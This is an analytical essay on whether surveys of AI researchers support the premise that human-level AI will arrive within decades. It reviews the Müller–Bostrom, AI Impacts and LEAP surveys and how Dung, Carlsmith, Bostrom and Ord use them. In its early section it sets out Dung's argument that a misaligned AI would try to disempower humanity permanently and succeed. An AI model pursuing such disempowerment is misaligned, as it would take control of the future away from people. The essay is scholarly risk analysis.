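# Surveys of AI Researchers as Evidence That Advanced AI Will Arrive Within Decades

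## The premise that advanced AI will arrive soon, and the inference from surveys

Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about when they expect machines to match or outdo humans at most or all kinds of work. One series, which Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts began in 2016, received 2,778 replies in its 2023 round. Some philosophers argue that AI may one day take control of the future from humans, and their arguments often include the premise that AI powerful enough to do this will be possible within decades. The surveys seem to be evidence for that premise, but whether they are good evidence depends on several assumptions needed to infer the premise from the respondents' answers.

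The AI that respondents forecast is usually called "human-level AI", which roughly means AI that can do what people do with their minds, about as well as they do it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) distinguishes three uses of the phrase. Some writers mean a single system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a human. Others mean a single system that can do anything a given human can do, without specifying whether that human is average or the best. Others mean a level of automation at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers this last use, which is close to the AI Impacts surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

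### An argument with a date in it

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published a version of the disempowerment argument with all its steps in view. By permanent disempowerment he means any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Extinction is one such condition. Another is a life like that of chimpanzees today, whose survival and surroundings depend on what a different species wants. In short form the argument runs:

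- P1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is itself capable of disempowering humanity for good.
- P2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
- P3. If someone builds such AI, at least one such system will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want.
- P4. If there are misaligned systems with this power, at least one of them will try to disempower humanity.
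- P5. If one of them tries, it will succeed by 2100.
- Conclusion. AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

In Dung's sense, an AI is capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried, which makes P5 very nearly true by definition. Humanity is capable of building such an AI if serious effort by states, companies and others would produce it, provided that nobody tried very hard to stop them. So P1 concerns feasibility, while P2 covers whether anyone will actually build it.

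P1 is an arrival premise, a claim that AI capable of disempowering humanity will be possible by a stated date. Carlsmith's first premise is also an arrival premise, with a date of 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides his premise into a claim about timelines and three further claims: that some of the systems will be highly capable, that some will pursue goals consistently over long periods, and that some will be aware of what they are and of their situation. A survey about dates bears on the timing claim and, through its definition of the event, on the capability claim, but not on the claims about goals and awareness.

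Dung describes the 2100 deadline as a compromise. A later year would make P1 easier to believe, while an earlier one would make the conclusion more radical and more important in practice. With 2100, the conclusion concerns the lifetimes of children born now. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers should live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. He adds that his main arguments do not strictly need a deadline, though timing affects how much today's systems can teach us about future risks.

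The date also changes what a sceptic has to believe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses a two-premise argument for AI risk to sort the ways humanity might survive. One is a "technical plateau", in which AI stops improving before it becomes powerful enough to be a threat. A sceptic who rejects an undated arrival premise has to expect something of that kind, while one who rejects P1 need only think that the technology will take until 2130.

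### Holding the premise with a probability

Nobody can yet know whether P1 is true, but a reader can have a subjective probability, or credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 100%. A person with a credence of 70% in rain tomorrow would regard $70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. A credence in P1 describes a person's confidence rather than a frequency, since the year 2100 will come only once.

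Dung invites readers to treat his premises in this way. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that all five premises are true together with some probability must give the conclusion at least that much:

P(disempowerment by 2100) ≥ P(P1) × P(P2, given P1) × … × P(P5, given P1 to P4)

The product is a minimum because there may be other routes to the same outcome. Dung makes this point in a later commentary, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), and gives deliberate misuse of AI by people as an example. That route also depends on the arrival of sufficiently powerful AI, so doubts about P1 apply to it too.

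Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six premises. He gave the arrival premise about 65% and arrived at roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, a figure he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Dividing the earlier 5% by 65% leaves about 8% for the other five premises together, given the first. If that 8% stayed fixed, lowering the arrival probability from 65% to 30% would reduce the total to a little over 2%, and certainty of arrival would raise it only to 8%. It might not stay fixed, because an early arrival would leave less time for work on alignment. A survey of arrival dates can therefore shift such an estimate noticeably, but it cannot turn a small risk into a large one unless the other premises already have high probabilities.

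Some critics distrust the whole exercise of forecasting AI. AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes this view, though it is about the probability of extinction rather than of advanced AI arriving. Carlsmith has some sympathy with scepticism about forecasts decades ahead, but thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", since whatever they do about the future amounts to a bet on it. Grace argues similarly in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already guessing. It seems right that some guess is unavoidable, but that leaves open whether AI researchers' guesses are any better than others.

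### Reading a forecast

A researcher might give human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. Joining these three points on a graph of probability against year gives a curve that statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. The researcher's median year is 2050, when the curve reaches 50%. The researcher gave no probability for 2070. Straight lines between the points put it at 66%, but a curve of another shape through the same points could give a different figure.

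Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), used much the same procedure on real answers. They collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves year by year. If one researcher's curve is at 66% in 2070 and a second researcher's is at 10%, the average for that year is 38%. The averaged curve is the aggregate forecast, and its median year is the figure newspapers tend to report.

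P1 has a fixed date, so the relevant number is usually the probability of arrival by 2100, not the median year. Two people may share a median year of 2050 while one gives 90% by 2100 and the other gives 55%, suspecting that the problem may prove intractable if nobody solves it soon. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against reducing the AI Impacts results to the year of a 50% chance and recommends giving at least two points on the probability curve.

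It is also easy to miss a condition attached to a median. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned the same experts and forecasters repeatedly since 2025, provides a case. In April and May 2026 its organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They defined this as a commercial system that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, the median expert, meaning the one in the middle when the answers stand in order, said 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065, but both figures assume that the event happens before 2100 at all. Multiplying through gives only about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere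 in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since the middle answers to different questions may come from different people.)

### From the answers to a belief

In its plainest form the inference takes one sentence. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) it appears as a reply to people who would put off the problem: many top AI researchers expect human-level AI fairly soon, "so urgency is warranted." The reasoning in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is more guarded. There the premise is that survey respondents differ widely but mostly expect HLMI this century, and the conclusion is that it seems prudent to direct some research at the risks immediately. Written out in full, the path from survey to credence has six steps:

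1. The researchers who took part in the surveys gave certain answers about when an advanced form of AI will be feasible.
2. Those answers do not depend much on the wording of the questions or on the method of averaging.
3. The event in the survey question is the event in the arrival premise, or near enough to it.
4. The respondents represent AI researchers.
5. AI researchers' forecasts track the truth: researchers tend to expect early arrival when arrival will be early, and late arrival when it will be late.
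6. So the arrival premise deserves a certain credence.

The inference is not deductive, and its steps can hold to a greater or lesser degree. One way to measure its strength is to divide the probability of the survey answers if the relevant AI were coming by the stated date by their probability if it were not. A reader who starts at even odds and puts this ratio at 3 should end at three to one, or 75%. At a ratio of 1, the reader learns nothing about arrival and stays at 50%. A failure in one of the steps therefore weakens the inference if it brings the ratio closer to 1, and destroys it if the ratio falls all the way to 1.

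The claim that forecasts track the truth (step 5) can fail in a way that leaves the surveys with no value as evidence. If researchers would give the same answers whatever the future held, perhaps because they were repeating a fashion in the field, then even a survey with a perfect sample and perfect wording would measure only professional opinion and provide no information about future AI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack the skills that forecasting takes. But inaccurate forecasts can still be useful, and a bias in a known direction can even be corrected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expected the best AI systems to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.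 Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's set of problems. If experts regularly expect progress to be slower than it is, their forecasts are poor guides to the exact year but may still support a claim that advanced AI will arrive by some date, since correcting the bias would move the predicted arrival earlier.

The surveyed event may not match the one in the premise (step 3). How much that weakens the inference depends on which event is harder to bring about. If machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would be capable of disempowering humanity, then P1 is at least as probable as HLMI by 2100. Dung and Carlsmith can both read the surveys this way, because they think AI short of full human level could be dangerous enough. For a reader who thinks disempowerment would take far more than skill at every job, the HLMI figure is only an upper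 limit on the probability of P1, so it does not support the premise. If the two events were unrelated, the surveys would not support it either.

Sensitivity to wording (step 2) mostly makes the result less precise, and how much depends on the date in the premise. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all tasks in 2023, the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047; when they asked about all occupations, it reached 50% only in 2116. For a premise dated 2100, the two curves give somewhat under 80% and somewhat under 50%, based on the points Adamczewski tabulates. Both are high enough to take seriously. For a premise dated 2050, they give just over 50% and just under 20%, so whether arrival is more likely than not depends on the wording. The averaging method adds some imprecision too, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also found in a separate survey from 2019. Large differences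 between answers to similar questions also suggest that respondents have no settled view, which is a reason to doubt that their forecasts are reliable.

Step 4 concerns who replied, and the response rate in 2023 was 15%. If the respondents' average probability for some date were 50%, the average among everyone the organisers contacted could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on the views of the other 85%. Only evidence about the people who did not reply can narrow that range. Even so, an unrepresentative sample weakens the inference less than it seems to. The respondents have to represent the profession only because the inference depends on the profession's authority. Good forecasters would be more useful to a reader than a representative sample of bad ones, even if the good forecasters were not typical of the profession.

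If the inference from the surveys fails, there is one less reason to believe P1, but that is not evidence against it. Dung argues for P1 mainly from the way language models have improved with scale, and that argument does not depend on the surveys.

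## How philosophers have used the surveys

Several well-known philosophical arguments about AI risk cite surveys of AI researchers, but for different purposes, and a survey can be good enough for one purpose and nearly useless for another. Some philosophers use a survey's dates as a first estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, while others compare the answers with a forecast made by another method. Philosophers also cite surveys as proof that working researchers share a worry that critics call science fiction, and as a reason not to put the probability of arrival close to zero.

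### Evidence for a date

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used a survey that he and fellow philosopher Vincent Müller had carried out in 2012 and 2013, partly for the book. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a reader who thinks a devastating war is likely should lower all three probabilities.

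Bostrom thought these figures gave too little probability to late dates. They allowed only a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, and he considered 10% too low even for 2100. He noted that AI researchers have a weak record of predicting progress in their own field, and that their more typical error has been to underestimate how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world. He drew what he called a weak conclusion from the survey, that without better data or analysis it may be reasonable to give HLMI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much earlier or much later. He wrote that the surveys at least suggest that the topic deserves a closer look.

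The survey has a larger role in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on the risks that threaten humanity's whole future. Ord describes the recent successes of deep learning, but these don't show when researchers might create artificial general intelligence (AGI). To address how likely AGI is, and when it might arrive, he uses the 2016 AI Impacts survey. On average, its respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance that this would happen as early as 2025. Ord cautions that these figures measure what experts find plausible rather than when AGI will actually arrive, and that the experts disagreed a great deal. He then takes the survey as his "starting point" and turns to what would follow if someone did create AGI.

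Later in the book he starts his own estimate of the risk from what he takes to be the expert community's overall view, roughly a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. That is more cautious than the date he quotes, because a 50% chance by 2061 implies a good deal more than 50% by 2120. His estimate still depends on this starting figure. If the true chance of arrival were one in four and the rest of his reasoning stayed the same, the risk from such AI would be half as large.

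In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) write that we may "soon" share the world with a new kind of highly capable thinking thing. In a footnote, they explain "soon" by citing the 2023 AI Impacts survey's 50% chance by 2047 and an aggregate forecast of 2032 for human-level AI, as of January 2024, from the public forecasting site Metaculus. They also warn that even experts find long-term technological forecasting hard, and that AI may be an especially difficult case. The two dates are fifteen years apart, so they cannot support anything more exact than "soon". But Bales et al. ask readers to judge the arguments by whether they are plausible, not by whether they are very probable or proved, and "soon" may be enough for that.

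Some arguments do not require advanced AI to arrive in a particular decade. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that effects on the far future should dominate our most important decisions today. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, ways to affect the far future include guiding the development of artificial superintelligence and reducing the risk of early extinction. For this kind of argument, the arrival date matters only insofar as it affects whether people alive now can still influence how superintelligence turns out.

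Anyone who uses a survey as direct evidence for when advanced AI will arrive needs every step of the inference from the answers to the date to hold. If one step fails, the problem is worst for a writer with no other evidence about timing. Bostrom could adjust the survey's dates because he had a separate opinion about how researchers go wrong, but a reader who has only the survey cannot tell whether to move the date, or in which direction.

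### A check on other forecasts

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that people will be able to build what he calls APS systems, at a feasible cost, before 2070. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. It also makes plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He says that he will not spend much time on the forecast. His views come partly from investigations at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published his report, and he adds three "quick data points":

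| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2020), based on the human brain and on trends in machine learning | AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | More than 65% by 2070 |
| Metaculus, April 2021 | Machines reach parity with human intelligence | 54% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, April 2021 | Someone publicly announces the first AGI | Median year 2038 |
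| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | More than 30% or more than 50% by 2066 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Full automation of labor | 3% or 10% by 2066 |

The survey has two figures for each event because AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the event to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the event was by a given year. The gap between the two events is harder to explain, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Carlsmith calls the experts' views "notably inconsistent" and thinks the specific numbers deserve little weight. His own estimate is about 65%. He does not use a formula to derive it from the three data points, but it is very close to Cotra's figure, and the survey seems to have added little beyond some reassurance that researchers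 did not all reject the idea.

Agreement between a survey and another forecast is most informative when the two are unlikely to share a mistake. Suppose that Cotra's model and the survey would each double the odds of arrival by 2070. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by four, and a reader who starts at 50% should end at 80%. If the respondents were only extrapolating the same trends in computing as Cotra, the survey adds almost nothing to her model, and the reader should end at about 67%. The 2016 respondents could not have copied Cotra's model, which appeared in 2020, but they may well have had the same trends in mind. The Metaculus forecasters of 2021 could have read both the model and the survey.

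Bostrom observed that his survey's results agreed with those of other surveys and with published interviews of about two dozen researchers. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, for instance, gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, which Bostrom judged fairly typical of experts in the area. This agreement makes it less likely that one small sample was a fluke, but it does little to rule out an error common to the whole profession.

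A check on a forecast is also useful only if the forecast could fail it. If the 2016 survey's medians had been about 50% for both events in both formats, a model's forecast of 5% would have needed explaining. Instead, the medians ranged from 3% to more than 50%, so almost any forecast for the 2060s would have been compatible with at least one of them.

Dung supports his premise differently. The performance of language models improves smoothly as developers increase model size, training data and computing power, and he knows of no important ability that fails to improve with scale. He concludes that the best-supported hypothesis is that further scaling will lead to AGI. For the date, he uses Cotra's projections that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow about ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100. He admits that the argument is tentative. In a footnote, he contrasts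 it with Carlsmith's approach, which he says relies on "second-order evidence like surveys", meaning evidence about what informed people believe rather than evidence about the technology.

The contrast is less sharp than the footnote suggests, because Cotra's model is also the first item on Carlsmith's list. Both philosophers would have to reconsider their views if her projections were badly wrong. That seems the best reason to want a survey as well, provided the respondents didn't just extrapolate the same curves.

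### A reply to the charge of science fiction

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the full account of their survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016) note that some people worry that superintelligent AI will arrive within a few decades and bring great risks, while others ignore the question or regard it as science fiction. They wanted to know how opinion was distributed, and they stress that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. They nevertheless conclude that experts think superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades and may well be bad for humanity, and that this should be reason enough to study its possible effects. They also give a more modest version of the argument that doesn't rely on the survey, saying that they know of no compelling reason why progress in AI should stop or why superintelligent systems should be good for us.

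Ord uses the 2016 survey to answer the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who called the case for existential risk from AI "very much a fringe argument". Etzioni said that famous outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were worried, but people who worked in the field were not. Ord accepts that this would be a good reason for scepticism if it were true. He replies first by naming prominent researchers who had warned of the danger, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg of DeepMind. He then cites the survey, in which 70% of the researchers agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous. 48% thought society should give AI safety research more priority, while 12% thought it should give it less. Half put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

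Those answers concern risk, so they do not directly support a claim about when advanced AI will arrive. Ord relies on the answers about dates when he adds that many researchers take seriously the possibility of AGI within fifty years. He cautions that none of this proves the risks are real.

Critics of the risk argument can cite surveys for the same purpose. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that philosophers have not shown that AI systems would pursue power to a degree that would be catastrophic for humanity. His introduction cites the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, Müller and Bostrom's survey, and one by Zhang and colleagues as signs that many researchers sympathise with claims about risk. He adapts the risk argument from a version that Carlsmith published in 2025, and gives its first premise the same deadline of 2070. He notes that one could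 attack that premise on technological grounds, but he makes a different objection. He can therefore accept the surveys as reports of what researchers think without agreeing with them or accepting any claim about when advanced AI will arrive.

For this purpose, it is enough that the respondents work in the field, meant what they said, and are too numerous to dismiss, even if their forecasts are inaccurate. Low response rates also matter less here than one might expect. Müller and Bostrom wrote to the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and 29 replied, with a median year of 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI. About half of the 29 therefore expected at least even odds by 2050. The medians leave out anyone who answered "never", and allowing for a few who may have done so, that half comes to a dozen or so people. Even if everyone who did not reply thought the idea absurd, a dozen of the hundred most-cited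 authors would be a minority worth hearing. But someone who wants to claim that most AI researchers expect HLMI by 2050 needs to know much more about the other 71.

### A reason against very low probabilities

Carlsmith gives an estimate of 65% and says he can imagine going somewhat lower, but he finds a figure below 10%, for example, "weirdly confident". He adds that the difficulty of such forecasts does not entitle anyone to assume a very low probability, or to act as if they had. Dung argues similarly, without relying on a survey, that if technological progress is hard to predict, we should be neither certain that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 nor extremely confident that it won't.

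Someone who gives human-level AI a 2% chance by 2070 has to believe that many surveyed researchers who gave it 30% or 50% are badly mistaken, and ought to be able to say why. Using the surveys to challenge such a low estimate requires much less forecasting skill from the researchers than using them to predict a date. Suppose a reader starts at 5% and thinks the survey answers are three times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2070 as if it won't. The reader's odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. To reach Carlsmith's 65%, the same reader would have to think the answers were about 35 times as likely. Even a mediocre survey might provide enough evidence for the smaller increase, but the larger one would require an extraordinarily good survey.

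Bostrom reports that some practitioners confidently expected HLMI between 2020 and 2040, while others were sure that it would never come or was indefinitely far off. This disagreement makes the median year a poor guide, but it also makes near-certainty in either direction harder to justify.

The figures Carlsmith quotes from the 2016 survey make it difficult to use in this way, though. The medians for full automation of labor by 2066 were 3% and 10%. So on that question the typical AI researcher gave a probability at or below the level he finds weirdly confident, and a sceptic could cite the same survey to show that very low probabilities are normal in the field. Carlsmith can answer that he prefers the threshold about tasks, and that AI could become dangerous before reaching even that. A sceptic may reply that "every task" is abstract, whereas people know what an occupation is, so the answers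 about jobs are more considered. Until one of them can say which question got the better answers, both can cite the survey. Carlsmith's objection to figures under 10% then has to rest mostly on his other evidence, and he may already see it that way, since he puts so little weight on the survey's numbers.

### What citations leave out

Survey figures tend to lose their qualifications when they are repeated. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Ord's book in the magazine Nautilus, includes the 50% chance by 2061 and the proposal to take it as a starting point, but omits the 10% chance by 2025 and the advice to interpret the figures with care. The book also says that many researchers take seriously the possibility of AGI within fifty years, whereas the extract says it is "not at all a fringe position" that AGI will be developed in that time. The extract's wording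 sounds more like a view that researchers hold than a possibility they refuse to rule out.

Papers can also cite a date without the question that produced it. The 2016 respondents gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, but of automating all human jobs only within 120 years. A reader who sees only the first figure cannot know that a closely related question produced a date 75 years later. Bales and colleagues describe the event behind the 2047 date as "superhuman general-purpose AI". They do not quote the survey's definition or mention the much later date, 2116, for the automation of all occupations. They caution that forecasting is hard, but a reader could accept that caveat and still suppose that the survey had produced only one date. Including the missing information takes little space, since Carlsmith fits both events and both question formats into a single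 bullet point.

Other papers rely on old surveys. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), who are management scholars rather than philosophers, cite Bostrom for the claim that the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. That estimate comes from 170 people who answered more than a decade before the paper appeared. They then cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but only for the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, although that survey also asked about dates.

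Using the older range hardly changes the date in this case, because 2047 falls inside it, but it leaves out a change in the event being forecast. Respondents in 2012 and 2013 were forecasting a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person, while those in 2023 were forecasting machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. If researchers now expect the harder achievement at about the time they used to expect the easier one, their expectations have probably moved a good deal earlier, though the two surveys reached different groups of people.

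Carlsmith's figures are also old, since he was writing in April 2021 and quoting answers from 2016. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast for the automation of all occupations was just under 20% by 2050 and higher by 2070. The comparison is rough, because he quotes medians, not an aggregate forecast. Still, anyone who now repeats his 3% or 10% as the opinion of AI researchers is very likely understating their forecasts. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and LEAP's organisers have since asked their experts about AGI. Their definition leaves out physical work, so the newer figures are forecasts of a different event.

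## What the surveys asked and what researchers answered

Surveys about when human-level AI will arrive go back to at least 1972. Most organisers defined human-level AI in their own way and questioned a different kind of expert, so two surveys may give different dates even if nobody has changed their mind. The main exception is AI Impacts, which has put almost identical questions to authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. A shift in those answers probably reflects a shift in researchers' expectations.

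### Polls before 2012

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to achieve computing with intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom, who collected earlier polls to compare with their own, took five values from his graph: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people instead, which would mean that a plausible 62 of the 67 answered. In that case 37 of the 62, or 60%, expected adult human-level computing by 2022. If the values are percentages, at least 37% of the group did.

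Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. The field was about to enter a bad period. Hubert Dreyfus published his critique *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and the Lighthill Report, a harsh review of British AI research, followed a year later.

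The next poll in Müller and Bostrom's collection is from 2006, when Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the summer workshop that launched the field. The audience included every living participant of the 1956 workshop and a group of graduate students funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The other 23 (19%) expected it within fifty years.

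These votes look very pessimistic beside later surveys, but the question was unusually demanding. Its wording closely follows the original workshop's proposal, which conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. A voter who thought machines could do any job but would never have a human sense of humour could reasonably choose "never". On another question that day, about when we will understand the mental steps of human thought well enough to simulate them, only 21% of 89 voters chose "never". The format also hid uncertainty. Someone who saw a 40% chance within fifty years and someone who saw no chance could both choose "more than 50 years".

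Two small polls then collected probability estimates. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI when a machine would reach several milestones. The 50% dates were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at another conference. They first asked about "human-level machine intelligence", telling respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

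These polls don't show that the field became much more optimistic between 2006 and 2011. People who attend a conference on AGI tend to think AGI is worth pursuing, and the two later polls described the event they asked about in less sweeping terms.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied group. They invited about 550 people and received 170 replies. They avoided established terms such as "AGI" and "singularity" because respondents might associate them with a particular camp. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could do the work of most professions no worse than "a typical human" does. One expert wrote back to ask what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" as well, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

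Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". The 50% medians for the four groups were:

- 2048 for 43 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 2040 for 72 participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks in 2012
- 2050 for 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers
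- 2050 for 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in AI

The median 50% date for all 170 respondents was 2040. According to Müller and Bostrom, the philosophy conference drew many critics of the idea that progress in AI would be easy, whereas participants at the AGI conferences were committed to building general intelligence. Even so, the medians of these two groups are only eight years apart. Individuals within each group disagreed much more, with standard deviations between 110 and 200 years.

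The mean 50% date was 2081, four decades later than the median. Respondents could choose years very far in the future but none before 2012, and a few very late answers can raise a mean substantially. If one respondent had chosen the year 3000 instead of 2040, the mean would have risen by almost six years, while the median would hardly have changed.

Both figures leave out the people who ticked "never": 2 for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the answers to an earlier question about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. About 18% of respondents, or some thirty people, ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed that should also have ticked "never" for a 10% chance, but only two people did. Perhaps many of the thirty misread the option or skipped the question about dates. Either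 way, some of the 170 do not seem to have thought hard about whether their answers were consistent.

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it is that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival and within thirty. The medians were 10% and 75%. The groups differed widely on this question, with a thirty-year median of 90% among those at the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors.

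### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, received 352 replies from researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The second received 738 replies, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as a rerun of the first with almost all the questions unchanged. In 2023 the organisers added four more publication venues and received 2,778 replies. A different team ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so its forecast dates do not belong in the series.

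The AI Impacts surveys kept Müller and Bostrom's term but gave it a much more demanding meaning. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. They also had to consider feasibility, not adoption, so surgery would count if machines could meet this standard, even if every hospital refused to use them. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, they had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

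The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives Müller and Bostrom's definition when it discusses the AI Impacts results. A reader of that review would think that researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would match typical humans at most professions by 2047, when they were forecasting something much harder.

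Other respondents answered a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They first gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for it. Finally, they gave a date for all occupations. They were not told to assume that science would continue without disruption.

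In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The survey assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views, and any large difference between the dates they gave must come from the questions. It also randomly assigned one of two formats. Fixed-probabilities questions asked in how many years the event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while fixed-years questions asked how likely it was by three future dates. Grace and colleagues say these dates were usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, though AI Impacts gives the last as 40 years for HLMI.

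In the aggregate forecast, which combines both formats, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 50% dates for FAOL were 2136, 2164 and 2116. In the 2023 survey, the 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37 mainly because time had passed. (In a first report on the second survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the date was 2059 rather than 2060.) The next survey came little more than a year later, and its date was thirteen years earlier.

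Several things suggest that opinion really did change. Grace and colleagues report that researchers from the four new venues had similar views to those from the original two, so the larger pool does not explain the difference. They also ran a significance test on the fixed-probabilities answers. If opinion had not changed, random variation in who replied would produce a difference as large as the one they found only about once in ten thousand times. There was also an obvious cause, since ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on the dangers of AI had come out between the two surveys.

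The FAOL date is less stable. It moved 28 years later between the first two surveys, while the HLMI date barely changed, and then moved 48 years earlier. It shifts this much partly because the FAOL curve rises slowly. In 2023 the curve went from just under 20% in 2050 to just under 50% in 2100, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. On a curve that flat, if respondents become six points more confident, the 50% date moves about ten years earlier. The large jumps in the FAOL date may therefore reflect fairly modest changes in what respondents thought.

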